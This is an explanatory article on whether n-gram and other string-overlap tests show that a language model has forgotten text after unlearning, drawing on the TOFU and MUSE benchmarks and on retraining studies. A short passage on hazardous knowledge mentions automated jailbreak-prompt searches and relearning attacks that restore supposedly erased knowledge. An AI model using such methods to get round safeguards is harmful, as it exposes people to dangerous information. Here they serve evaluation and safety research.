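# Can n-gram matching show that a language model has forgotten a passage?

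## Unlearning and three meanings of "forgotten"

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for removing the effect of some training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. For a large language model, that data is text, such as a novel, a set of news articles or somebody's medical record. A quick and common way to check whether unlearning worked is to compare the model's output with the deleted text and look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. N-gram matching is the main kind of string-overlap test, which scores an output only by the words it shares, in order, with the passage. Whether a low score shows that the model has forgotten the passage depends on what "forgotten" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

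### How a passage gets into a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the model's probabilities. At each position in an existing text, the training procedure computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its computations) to reduce this loss.

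Most of what a model learns this way is general patterns, but each repetition of the same text raises the probability of its exact words. Suppose we give a model the first six words of the invented sentence "The Harrow Lane ferry left at ten past six with eleven goats and a piano that nobody had paid for," counting each word as one token. If the model assigns each of the remaining fourteen words a probability of 0.3, which is high for text it has never seen, sampling produces the whole sentence about once in 21 million attempts. If repetition has raised each probability to 0.99, sampling produces it 87 percent of the time. The second model has memorised the sentence, meaning that it gives the sentence a much higher probability than comparable text it never saw. The sentence is also extractable, which means that the model produces it within a realistic number of attempts.

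*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on a set of invented biographies. After only five passes, a word-overlap score between the model's answers and the true ones rose from 0.36 to 0.98.

### Deletion requests and the methods that answer them

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reasons for wanting to remove text from a model. The model may output private details such as social security numbers, reproduce copyrighted books, or help someone overcome the obstacles to making a biological weapon. Privacy is the oldest of these motives. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take that right to cover trained models as well as databases, but *Machine Unlearning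 Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes this reading as very much open to debate.

The forget set is the text that the model should lose, and the retain set is the rest of the training text. The original model was trained on both. Applying an unlearning method to it produces the unlearned model. The retrained model was trained from the start on the retain set alone. Researchers use it as the reference for real forgetting, since text that a model was not trained on cannot have shaped its weights. Retraining is also the obvious way to honour a removal request, but retraining a large model for every request costs far too much, so researchers developed cheaper unlearning methods.

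The crudest method, gradient ascent, reverses training on the forget set, so that each step raises the loss. The loss has no upper limit, and Zhang and colleagues found that the updates stay large even after the text has been removed, until the model writes gibberish. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, to limit the damage. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as rejected answers and pushes their probability below the level the original model gave them, with updates that shrink as the probability falls. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimNPO, which drops the comparison with the original model because it directs too much of NPO's updating to passages the original model barely knew. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on hidden states, the vectors that a layer of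 the model computes for each token. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes RMU as driving the hidden states for forget-set text towards a fixed random vector while holding those for retain-set text near their original values.

Gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO all directly lower the probability of the forget set's exact tokens. A string-overlap test depends on almost the same quantity, so we should expect low overlap after any of these methods, even if little else in the model has changed.

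### Two test beds

Most of the experiments on this question use one of two benchmarks. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the pairs from preset details such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions, so that no model could have been trained on these facts from another source. The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 pairs), and the rest form the retain set. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) still uses the same splits. Two more sets of questions, on real authors and general world facts, measure how much unlearning damages the model's other knowledge.

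TOFU also statistically compares the unlearned model with the retrained model. For each forget-set question, it divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, then compares these ratios in the two models. A p-value above 0.05 means that the test does not detect a significant difference between them. In 2024, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05 on the smallest forget set, even after ten passes. NPO and later SimNPO improved on the early methods by this measure.

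*MUSE* (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation), by Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), uses two bodies of real prose. News consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, divided at random into a forget set, a retain set and a held-out set that no model trains on. Books uses the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and pages from a fan wiki about them as the retain set. In both cases the researchers started from a base model that had seen none of this material. They trained it for five passes on the forget and retain sets to get the original model, and trained a second copy on the retain set only to get the retrained one. "From the start" here therefore means from a common base model, as it does in TOFU. Each body of text comes as the prose itself, for testing the wording, and as question-and-answer pairs drawn from it, for testing the content.

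The scores run from 0 to 100. On reproducing the novels, the original model scores 99.8 and the retrained model 14.3. On questions about the novels, the retrained model still scores 28.9, because its training data includes the fan wiki and some answers are easy to guess or overlap with the right one by chance. Since the retrained model scores above zero on both measures, zero is the wrong target for unlearning.

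### Three claims

"The model has forgotten the passage" can mean any of the following:

- (A) The model does not output the wording.
- (B) The model behaves like the retrained model.
- (C) Nobody can recover the passage from the model's weights.

Bogen and colleagues make a related distinction between suppressing content in a model's outputs and removing the influence of data from the model itself. Claim A concerns only suppression. It must also state the conditions under which it holds, because a model that avoids a sentence under greedy decoding may still produce it under sampling. Maini and colleagues use the term "illusion of forgetting" for cases where greedy decoding gives a wrong answer although the probability of the right one hasn't changed. Claim B covers all behaviour, including answers to questions and the probabilities from which text is generated. Claim C concerns what a determined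 person could do with access to the model's weights.

Suppose the ferry sentence comes from a short story in the forget set. Someone prompts the unlearned model with the opening words "The Harrow Lane ferry left at" ten thousand times, and it always continues with something harmless about noon and an empty quay. Other openings from the story don't elicit its text either. A holds on that evidence.

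When asked what nobody had paid for on the Harrow Lane ferry, the same model answers "a piano". The retrained model, which never saw the story, guesses that it was the tickets, so B fails. B also fails on the probabilities. "Ten" is an ordinary word to find after "left at", and the retrained model gives it a chance of perhaps one in thirty, while the unlearned model gives it one in a billion. A probability that low is a sign that someone has targeted this sentence.

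Finally, suppose someone with access to the weights briefly trains the unlearned model on a few other paragraphs of the story, none of which mentions goats or a piano. Researchers call this relearning. The unlearned model now completes the ferry sentence word for word, but the retrained model does not after the same training. So C fails as well, although the n-gram test's result was correct for the outputs it scored.

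A model can also satisfy B and fail A. If a newspaper in the retain set quoted the ferry sentence, the retrained model may output it, and a perfect imitation of that model would then do the same. Bogen and colleagues give a real example from image generation. The developers of CommonCanvas trained it without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it can still generate something very like him because the data included people's holiday photographs from Disney World. A model can also satisfy C and fail B. If gradient ascent has reduced a model to producing gibberish, it may well have lost the passage along with everything else, but it behaves nothing like the retrained model.

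Failures of B on real text are easy to find. The table shows results from MUSE News, which Lee and colleagues published in 2024. The first two columns are overlap scores on the forget set, for continuing the articles and for answering questions about them. The third is an overlap score for questions about the retain set, where higher is better.

| Model | Wording | Answers | Retained answers | Trace of training |
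|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 105.8 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 108.1 |

The last column comes from a membership inference test, which tries to tell forget-set articles from held-out ones by the probabilities that the model gives their tokens. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and both 0 and 1 are perfect separation. The retrained model scores 0.47. The column gives each model's percentage difference from that score, so 105.8 corresponds to a score of about 0.97.

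NPO with retain-set training repeats the ferry case. Its wording score falls from 58.4 before unlearning to 1.2, but the model still answers questions about the deleted articles far better than the retrained model does. The membership test also identifies those articles almost every time, now because the model gives them abnormally low probabilities. Even the 1.2 is evidence against B, since a model that had never read the articles would score about 20. Gradient difference matches the retrained model on answers but not on the other measures. NPO alone scores zeros because it destroys the model.

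*GROM* (2026) has since introduced a method that brings the membership figure on MUSE News to −3.80, close to the retrained model's zero, while NPO and gradient difference remain above 100 in the same comparison. This is progress on one part of B, but it leaves C unresolved.

### Which claim each reason needs

If a copyright complaint is that a model prints pages of a novel, A is enough, because the model only has to stop printing them. An n-gram test may still be too narrow for copyright, because American courts ask whether two works are substantially similar in expression, and a close imitation can be substantially similar without sharing long runs of words.

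Scholars and courts also disagree about whether only a model's outputs matter. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that a model that has memorised a work is itself a copy of it under copyright law, and that printing the work is only a symptom. In 2026 a Munich court took a similar view in a case that the German collecting society GEMA brought against the music generator Suno. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to a compressed music file and counted memorisation in it as an infringement separate from the outputs, which contradicted a British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. Where the Munich view holds, satisfying A does not remove the infringement in the model itself, so the rights holder has reason to ask for C.

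Privacy usually requires at least B. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient whose record was used to train a diagnostic model. An outsider who can tell that the record was in the training data has learned something about the patient's health, even if the model never outputs any of it. Legal requirements vary. A person may object to the use of their data in itself, and then a method that cannot guarantee removal would probably not be enough, whatever the model outputs. In other settings, suppression has been enough. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that let Google hide search results without deleting the underlying data. If a developer publishes the weights, C matters as well, since anyone can then try relearning.

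For dangerous knowledge, C is the meaning that matters, and the exact wording hardly does, because a paraphrased recipe works as well as the original. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and they wanted the knowledge to stay out of reach even under deliberate attack. An automated search for prompts that break a model's safeguards extracted the answers from the original model in under 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. This was encouraging, though the test used only one prompt from each of two fields. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) cites later work in which light further training, or direct manipulation of hidden states, brought back knowledge that had seemed erased.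 Meeting B would not be enough here either, since a retrained model may still piece together from the remaining text what the deleted papers said.

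## How n-gram matching scores a model's output

An n-gram test checks claim A, that the model does not output the wording. The tester gives the model the beginning of the passage, lets it continue, and counts the runs of words that the continuation shares with the real text. The tester must choose the prompt, the rule for picking tokens, the length of the runs and the score that counts as copying, and these choices can change whether the same model passes.

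### Prompting and decoding

The tester splits the passage into a prefix and a suffix, prompts the model with the prefix, and compares its output with the suffix. *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) used 64 tokens of a web page as the prefix and the next 32 as the suffix; for books, it used 200 and 50. The paper was testing a training method, also called ParaPO, that makes a model prefer paraphrases of memorised text to the text itself.

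A long prefix usually makes the suffix easier to produce than a short one, so *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) averages over prefixes of different lengths. For a 200-token passage, its formula covers 190 prompts, from an empty one to nearly the whole passage.

The rest of the prompt also affects how much a model copies. Chen and colleagues trained one version of Tulu 3 8B, an open chat model, to follow a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's text) that read either "Copying: No" or "Copying: Yes". With the same weights, the model reproduced 0.1 percent of the web snippets under "No" and 14.4 percent under "Yes". Someone who tested it only with "No" would have concluded that it hardly copies at all.

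The tester also chooses a decoding rule. Greedy decoding takes little compute and gives a single fixed output, but it can miss a passage that the model often produces. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. When Llama 1 13B continues a prefix from the novel greedily, it departs slightly from Fitzgerald's text, so a test for exact copies finds nothing. When it samples from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, it produces the exact text about one time in seven (probability 0.143), almost as often as it produces the greedy continuation (0.148).

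For exact copies, the tester does not need to generate any text. The probability of the suffix is the product of the probabilities that the model gives each of its tokens, with all the true text before that token supplied:

P(suffix) = P(token 1 | prefix) × P(token 2 | prefix, token 1) × … × P(last token | everything before it)

The model computes all of these probabilities in one pass over the passage. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if the product of the probabilities is at least 0.001, which means at least one success per thousand attempts on average.

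### Scoring four outputs

Suppose the suffix is the ferry sentence, which has 20 words, and the prefix is the paragraph before it in the story. Here are four things that a model might write, each also 20 words long:

- Exact copy: "The Harrow Lane ferry left at ten past six with eleven goats and a piano that nobody had paid for."
- Edited copy, with every fifth word changed: "The Harrow Lane ferry sailed at ten past six carrying eleven goats and a harmonium that nobody had paid off."
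- Paraphrase: "Ten minutes after six the boat set off from Harrow Lane carrying eleven goats and one piano, its bill unsettled."
- Recipe: "For the soup, chop two onions and a carrot, then fry them in butter until they begin to turn brown."

The calculations below treat each word as one token and ignore capitals and punctuation.

N-gram overlap, as Jang and colleagues define it, is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the suffix:

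Overlap = (n-grams in the output that occur in the suffix) ÷ (all n-grams in the output)

A text of 20 words contains 16 five-grams, one starting at each of the first 16 words. The exact copy shares all of them, but the edited copy shares none because any five consecutive words include a changed one. Because the formula divides by the length of the output, a model can score 1 if it quotes ten words and stops, or if it gets stuck repeating one phrase from the passage.

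The longest shared run is the largest number of consecutive words the two texts share, which is four for the edited copy. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) builds on this measure to find long copies with small changes. Its procedure finds the longest run shared by a book and a model's output, then repeats the search on the text to either side of each run it finds. It then merges neighbouring runs and discards any block that is still too short to be evidence of copying. If the merging rule allows a gap of one word, the four short runs in the edited copy become one near-verbatim block.

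ROUGE-L, which researchers developed for judging automatic summaries, allows gaps from the start. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between:

Recall = LCS ÷ (words in the suffix)

Precision = LCS ÷ (words in the output)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The edited copy keeps 16 of the 20 words in order, so recall, precision and F1 are all 0.80. The three scores differ when the output and the original passage have different lengths. If a model writes the ferry sentence exactly and then adds 60 words, recall is still 1, but precision falls to 0.25 and F1 to 0.40. The limit on output length therefore affects the score. VerbMem, the score for wording in MUSE, is the average ROUGE-L F1 over the forget set. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a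 shared software library for unlearning tests, stops the output at 128 new tokens when computing VerbMem. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses VerbMem for MUSE but ROUGE-L recall for TOFU, so ROUGE-L figures from the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

BLEU comes from machine translation. It combines the overlaps for runs of one, two, three and four words:

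BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the n-gram overlap, except that a repeated n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the suffix. B penalizes short outputs. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the suffix, and e^(1 − suffix length ÷ output length) otherwise. For the edited copy, p₁ to p₄ are 16/20, 12/19, 8/18 and 4/17, so the score is 0.48.

Edit distance counts changes instead of matches. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of substitutions, insertions and deletions that turns one text into the other. Both are 4 for the edited copy. But if a model adds one word at the start of an otherwise perfect copy, every later word shifts by one position, so the Hamming distance is nearly the length of the sentence, while the Levenshtein distance is only 1.

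| Output | Single words shared | Five-grams shared | Longest run | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Levenshtein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 20 of 20 | 16 of 16 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Edited copy | 16 of 20 | 0 of 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 4 |
| Paraphrase | 9 of 20 | 0 of 16 | 3 | 0.35 | 0 | 18 |
| Recipe | 4 of 20 | 0 of 16 | 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 20 |

Five-gram overlap gives the edited copy the same score as the recipe. ROUGE-L gives all four outputs different scores, but the recipe still gets 0.15 because "the", "and" and "a" happen to come in the same order in the recipe and the passage. That would be 15 on MUSE's 100-point scale, close to the 14.3 that the retrained model scores on the Harry Potter novels. Much of that 14.3 may therefore come from matches between common English words.

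*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that ROUGE also gives every word the same weight. An output that changes "eleven goats" to "twelve goats" and copies everything else scores 0.95 despite the factual error, while the paraphrase scores 0.35 even though all its facts are right. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) reports the same problem in real outputs on TOFU, where wrong answers phrased like the reference score high and correct answers in other words score lower. This matters little when testing whether a model outputs the passage's wording, but it matters more in MUSE's KnowMem, which uses ROUGE to score answers to questions.

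### Scores that supply the true text

With every measure so far except the probability of the suffix, one wrong word can make the rest of the output wrong too. Suppose a model has memorised the ferry sentence except for the second word, where it gives "Barrow" a slightly higher probability than "Harrow". Under greedy decoding it writes "The Barrow", and may then continue with a story about a wheelbarrow. Its ROUGE-L score could be no higher than the recipe's.

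Exact memorisation avoids this by supplying the true text at every step, whatever the model would have written itself:

Exact memorisation = (positions where the model's most probable next token is the true one) ÷ (tokens in the suffix)

If the model predicts every word except "Harrow", it scores 0.95. Jang and colleagues used almost the same measure under the name memorisation accuracy.

Extraction strength depends on how much of the text the tester has to supply before the model can finish it exactly under greedy decoding:

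Extraction strength = 1 − k ÷ T

T is the length of the suffix, and k is the smallest number of its opening tokens that the tester must add to the prompt. For the model that gets "Harrow" wrong, the tester must add two words, so its extraction strength is 0.90. A single mistake lowers the score more if it comes late in the suffix. If the model's one mistake were "piano", the fifteenth word, the tester would have to add 15 words and extraction strength would be only 0.25, although exact memorisation would still be 0.95.

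Exact memorisation needs a baseline, since a model can predict many tokens of a text it was not trained on. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) illustrates this with nine tokens of a TOFU answer about an author's parents, a florist and a game developer. After unlearning, the model no longer predicts the factual tokens ("florist", "game" and "developer"), but it still predicts the six grammatical ones, for a score of 0.67.

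Shkabrii and colleagues compare the score with a guessing baseline, which is how often the model's predictions would match tokens drawn at random from the forget set. On TOFU this is about 0.01. Jang and colleagues instead measured how well a model predicts real text that it was not trained on. Three sizes of GPT-Neo, an open model, scored between 0.30 and 0.34. The second baseline is more useful for judging forgetting, because a model trained without the passage would still have learned English. So a score of 0.30 on a deleted passage can be normal, even though it is far above random guessing.

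### Choosing n

With a small n, the test counts common words and phrases as matches. With n = 1, the recipe shares a fifth of its words with the ferry sentence. With a large n, small edits can hide a copy, because a changed word breaks every n-gram that contains it. If a model copies the ferry sentence and changes only the tenth word, 11 of the 16 five-grams still match, but only one of the 11 ten-grams does. If a model changes every tenth word of a book, a test with n = 10 finds no matches, however long the book is.

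How large n has to be depends on how much text the output is compared with. Few five-word runs will match a single 20-word sentence by accident, but nearly all of them will match something in a huge collection of text. Chen and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write stories and compared them with the Pile, a widely used 825-gigabyte collection of training text. They found only 17.3 percent of the stories' 11-grams in the Pile but 99.0 percent of the five-grams, so a five-gram match there is close to meaningless.

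Jang and colleagues chose n = 10 for single passages, assuming that ten consecutive tokens count as a successful extraction, and also tried 5, 20 and 40. They counted tokens, and ten tokens are usually fewer than ten words. Two models may also split the same sentence into different tokens, so ten tokens may cover more text in one model than in the other. Counting words avoids this problem if the tester uses one rule for where a word begins and ends.

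Capitals and punctuation need a rule too. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026), which searches a large body of text for runs of words from songs and books, keeps punctuation and spacing unchanged. Under such a rule, "six" and "six," do not match. If a model gets every word of the ferry sentence right but adds a comma after "six" and another after "goats", it shares only 8 of the 16 five-grams. If capitals must match too, the paraphrase's ROUGE-L score falls from 0.35 to 0.25, because "Ten", "the" and "piano," no longer match "ten", "The" and "piano". Curly quotation marks and line breaks cause similar mismatches in novels. It usually makes sense to convert both texts to lower case and strip the punctuation before comparing them, but not with computer code, where a bracket or a capital letter can change what the program does.

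### Setting the threshold

The tester must set a threshold to decide whether a score counts as reproduction. Chen and colleagues count a snippet as reproduced if its ROUGE-L recall exceeds 0.5, and report the percentage of snippets that meet this condition. The edited copy of the ferry sentence is a reproduction under their rule but not under an exact-match rule, and it shares no ten-grams with the original.

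Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if all the continuations within a set number of edits of the original have a combined probability of at least 0.001. Computing this total exactly is infeasible, because a 50-token suffix and a 32,000-token vocabulary allow more than a trillion continuations with at most two substitutions. The researchers instead use a search that keeps only the most probable partial continuations at each step. This gives a lower bound on the total and takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. On Wikipedia text, allowing near-verbatim copies raised the share of passages extractable from OLMo 2 32B, an open model, from 1.42 to 2.57 percent. For some passages, which a test for exact copies would have missed, the probability rose from zero to more than 0.85.

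Jang and colleagues set their threshold at the average score on 10,000 passages that the models had not seen in training. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, this was a ten-gram overlap of 5.68 percent. On the passages chosen for deletion, the model scored 67.6 percent before unlearning and 1.9 percent afterwards. One passage was a list of HarperCollins offices around the world. Given the first 100 tokens, the original model completed the list perfectly, while the unlearned model soon made mistakes and then produced rambling text about "levels".

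A measured threshold is better than an arbitrary one because it allows for the matches that ordinary writing produces. But Jang and colleagues count any score at or below the average as forgotten, so a model that avoids the passage unnaturally well passes even though it fails claim B. MUSE also treats lower scores as better when it marks whether each method meets its criterion for wording. However, Lee and colleagues report the retrained model's score beside the others, so readers can see when a score is below the normal level as easily as when it is above.

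The result also depends on how a test combines scores from different passages. VerbMem is an average, so a model that copies one passage in a hundred exactly, and writes something like the soup recipe for the other 99, scores about 0.16 instead of 0.15. If the copied passage is somebody's medical record, the average hides the most important result. Chen and colleagues' percentage would show it as 1 percent, but would not detect a model that copies 45 percent of every passage.

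### Matching against a whole corpus

The tests above compare an output with one known passage. Chen and colleagues also asked the models for stories, poems and speeches without giving them a prefix from any source, then measured what share of the 11-grams in the sampled answers occurred anywhere in the Pile. This test shows how much a model copies when nobody is trying to make it copy. It does not identify the passage that a user wants deleted, which is a tiny part of the Pile. The Pile is also only a stand-in for the training data of Llama 3.1 8B, though the two probably draw on similar web pages.

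The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same model. Chen and colleagues used NPO to make Llama 3.1 8B unlearn a set of books. The share of book snippets it reproduced fell from 15.6 percent to zero, but the 11-gram overlap between its creative writing and the Pile was 17.3 percent before unlearning and 17.7 percent after. Unlearning had stopped the model from continuing those books when prompted with them, but had not reduced its general tendency to copy. A tester who saw only the overlap figures would have thought the method had failed.

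*What to Forget in Unlearning?* uses corpus matching in the other direction, to find out how much of a work appears in a body of text:

Coverage = (words of the work that lie in a run of at least N words found in the corpus) ÷ (all words of the work)

The search starts with runs of five words, since shorter ones turn up by chance, and extends each run until it no longer finds a match. It can show whether a passage in the forget set also occurs in the retain set, in which case even the retrained model may produce it. Because the search doesn't involve a model, it cannot show what a model remembers.

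## When a match is evidence that the model remembers the passage

If an unlearned model completes a passage from the forget set word for word, that suggests it remembers the passage, though a model that had never seen the passage might write the same words. The less likely that is, the stronger the evidence of memory. Researchers have estimated this likelihood by deleting passages from the training data and retraining, and by testing a model on comparable text that it never saw.

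### Matches with other causes

Some text is so regular that a competent model can complete it without having seen it. The ten times table is an obvious example, but this also happens with technical writing. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab prompted Pythia 6.9B, an open model, with part of a list of medical abbreviations, and it continued with the exact words of a sequence that occurs only once in its training data. An earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training had reached that sequence, wrote the same words, so the match doesn't show that the model remembered the sequence.

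A model can predict some words in a memorised passage without remembering it. The first sentence of the Harry Potter novels ends with "thank you very much", and most models of Pythia's size can reproduce it verbatim. When the Stanford researchers altered the hidden states of such a model, they found that "thank" depended on the name Dursley in the prompt, while "much" depended only on "thank" and "very". Four matching words are therefore weaker evidence of memorisation than four independent correct guesses would be.

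A model can also learn the words from another source. Websites reuse the same template thousands of times with a different surname or book title, and books quote older books. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Suzanne Collins's 2025 novel *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". A model trained before the novel came out may reproduce those lines. It does remember them, but deleting the novel from the training data would make no difference.

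Finally, the model may be copying the passage from the prompt. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open chat model, 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts from its training data and 3,000 from entries written later, and asked it to repeat them. It copied 70.1 percent of the first set exactly and 70.6 percent of the second, so success on this task is not evidence that the model remembers a passage.

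Less obvious prompts can have the same problem. Some researchers search automatically for a prompt that makes a model produce a target sentence, and count the sentence as memorised if the prompt has fewer tokens than the sentence. Using a slightly relaxed version of this method, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B very likely to write a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But they also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. That prompt contained several words from the remark.

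### Deleting passages and retraining

The most direct way to find out whether a match depends on a passage is to train the model again without it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this for tens of thousands of passages at once. They used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and trained models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. The models came in four sizes, the largest with 2.8 billion weights.

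The researchers took the first 50 tokens of every training document, prompted the model with the first 25, and checked whether greedy decoding produced the other 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 sequences. They then deleted those sequences from the training data and trained a new model of the same size on the rest.

They repeated this with four deletion rules. The mildest removed only exact copies of the 50 tokens. The others removed every 50-token stretch of training text that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with any of the sequences. The table shows the results for the 1.6-billion-weight model.

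| What the researchers deleted | Training tokens left | Sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| Stretches sharing a 20-token run | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| Stretches sharing a 10-token run | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| Stretches sharing a 5-token run | 69% | 1.1% |

Results were similar for the other model sizes. After exact copies were deleted, the smallest model still completed 48 percent of its sequences and the largest 41 percent. Under the five-token rule, the models completed 1.0 to 1.8 percent.

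Most of the printed examples that survived the mildest rule are boilerplate, such as citations from the study-guide site Course Hero, family-history pages that differ only in the surname, and entries from a plant catalogue. A few are well-known texts, such as the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. The survivors become more mechanical under stricter rules. Under the five-token rule, they include the ten times table, the letters of the alphabet, the abbreviations of the US states and a list of presidents with their terms of office. Liu and colleagues also tested whether other models, trained on different data, could complete the survivors. The share these models could complete rose as the rules became stricter, as one would expect if more of the survivors were patterns that any model can continue.

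To find out where the surviving sequences came from, the researchers searched the training data for text within 20 edits of them. The search takes a lot of computation, so they ran it for only six sequences, two for each of the three milder rules. They found near-duplicates for all six. One copy of the Sixth Amendment had an ellipsis in place of "speedy and public", and another lacked a comma, which is enough of a difference that a rule deleting only exact matches would miss it.

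Six is a small sample of about 60,000 survivors, but the longer lists of random examples support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model composed a distinctive passage without a similar text or an obvious pattern to work from.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the exact-copy condition with a newer model and more data. They took 1,000 sequences that a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B could complete, removed every exact copy from the training data, and retrained the model from scratch on 210 billion tokens. The new model completed 74.4 percent of the sequences. This figure may be so much higher than 40 percent because many of the sequences that the checkpoint could complete were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions. Bordt and Pawelczyk did not try the stricter deletion rules, so only the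 original experiment supports the fall to 1 percent.

Near-duplicates can also be hard to recognise. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues chose recent texts of about 250 tokens, including a *New York Times* article and a Google blog post, that their models were very unlikely to have been trained on. They made 2,000 damaged copies of each text and briefly trained models on them. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones, in different places in each copy. Even a model with half a billion weights could then complete one of the texts word for word, although it had never been trained on a clean copy. Models mostly failed to learn a text when it was cut into 25-token pieces surrounded by random tokens.

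2,000 such copies of a passage are unlikely to appear on the web by accident. But the experiment shows that training data can contain all the information needed to reproduce a text even when a search for shared n-grams finds nothing. If someone uses such a search to delete a passage and then retrains, the new model may still remember it.

### Comparing the passage with unseen text

Retraining a large model to check a few matches is rarely practical. Cooper and colleagues keep the model fixed and compare the passage with other text instead. The tester collects passages that the model cannot have seen but that otherwise resemble the one in question, with the same kind of source, format and length. These are the controls. The tester prompts the model in the same way for the passage and for every control, and gives each a score, such as the probability that the model writes the true continuation.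 With N controls, the conformal p-value is:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) ÷ (N + 1)

Suppose the tester has 999 short stories that came out after the model's training, and only two of them score at least as high as the ferry story. Then p is 3/1,000, or 0.003. If the model had never seen the ferry story, the story's score would be one more draw from the same pool, and each of the 1,000 possible ranks would be equally likely, so it would rank in the top three only three times in a thousand. This holds for any distribution of scores. A p of 0.003 does not mean there is a 0.3 percent chance that the model never saw the story.

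The tester decides in advance how many false alarms to accept, say 0.1 percent, and claims memorisation only if p is no higher than that. With 999 controls, the passage has to score higher than all of them. With fewer controls, p can never be as low as 0.001, so the tester could never claim memorisation. The false-alarm rate applies to each passage separately, so somebody who tests 5,000 unseen passages at 0.1 percent should expect about five false alarms.

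The test depends on a good choice of controls. If the tester compares a software licence with unseen novels, the licence will probably score higher than all of them even if the model doesn't remember it, because licences are more predictable than novels. The right controls would be unseen licences. The test can also miss real memorisation if the model has seen text in some of the controls, because their high scores raise the threshold.

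Cooper and colleagues tried the comparison on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the data ends. The model continued each 50-token prompt by greedy decoding.

When the suffix was 10 tokens long, the model reproduced 7.54 percent of the training passages exactly, but it also reproduced 91 of the 5,000 unseen ones, which gives a false-positive floor of 1.84 percent. (The floor counts one extra match, as the p-value does.) So about a quarter of the apparent extraction, 1.84 out of 7.54, is no more than the model achieves on text it never saw. With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced 0.74 percent of the training passages against a floor of 0.04 percent. That floor comes from a single unseen passage, which contained older text.

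A ten-token match is therefore poor evidence about any one passage, although Jang and colleagues counted it as a successful extraction. A 50-token match is much better evidence, at least for prose like Wikipedia's. Liu and colleagues used 25-token suffixes, which fall in between.

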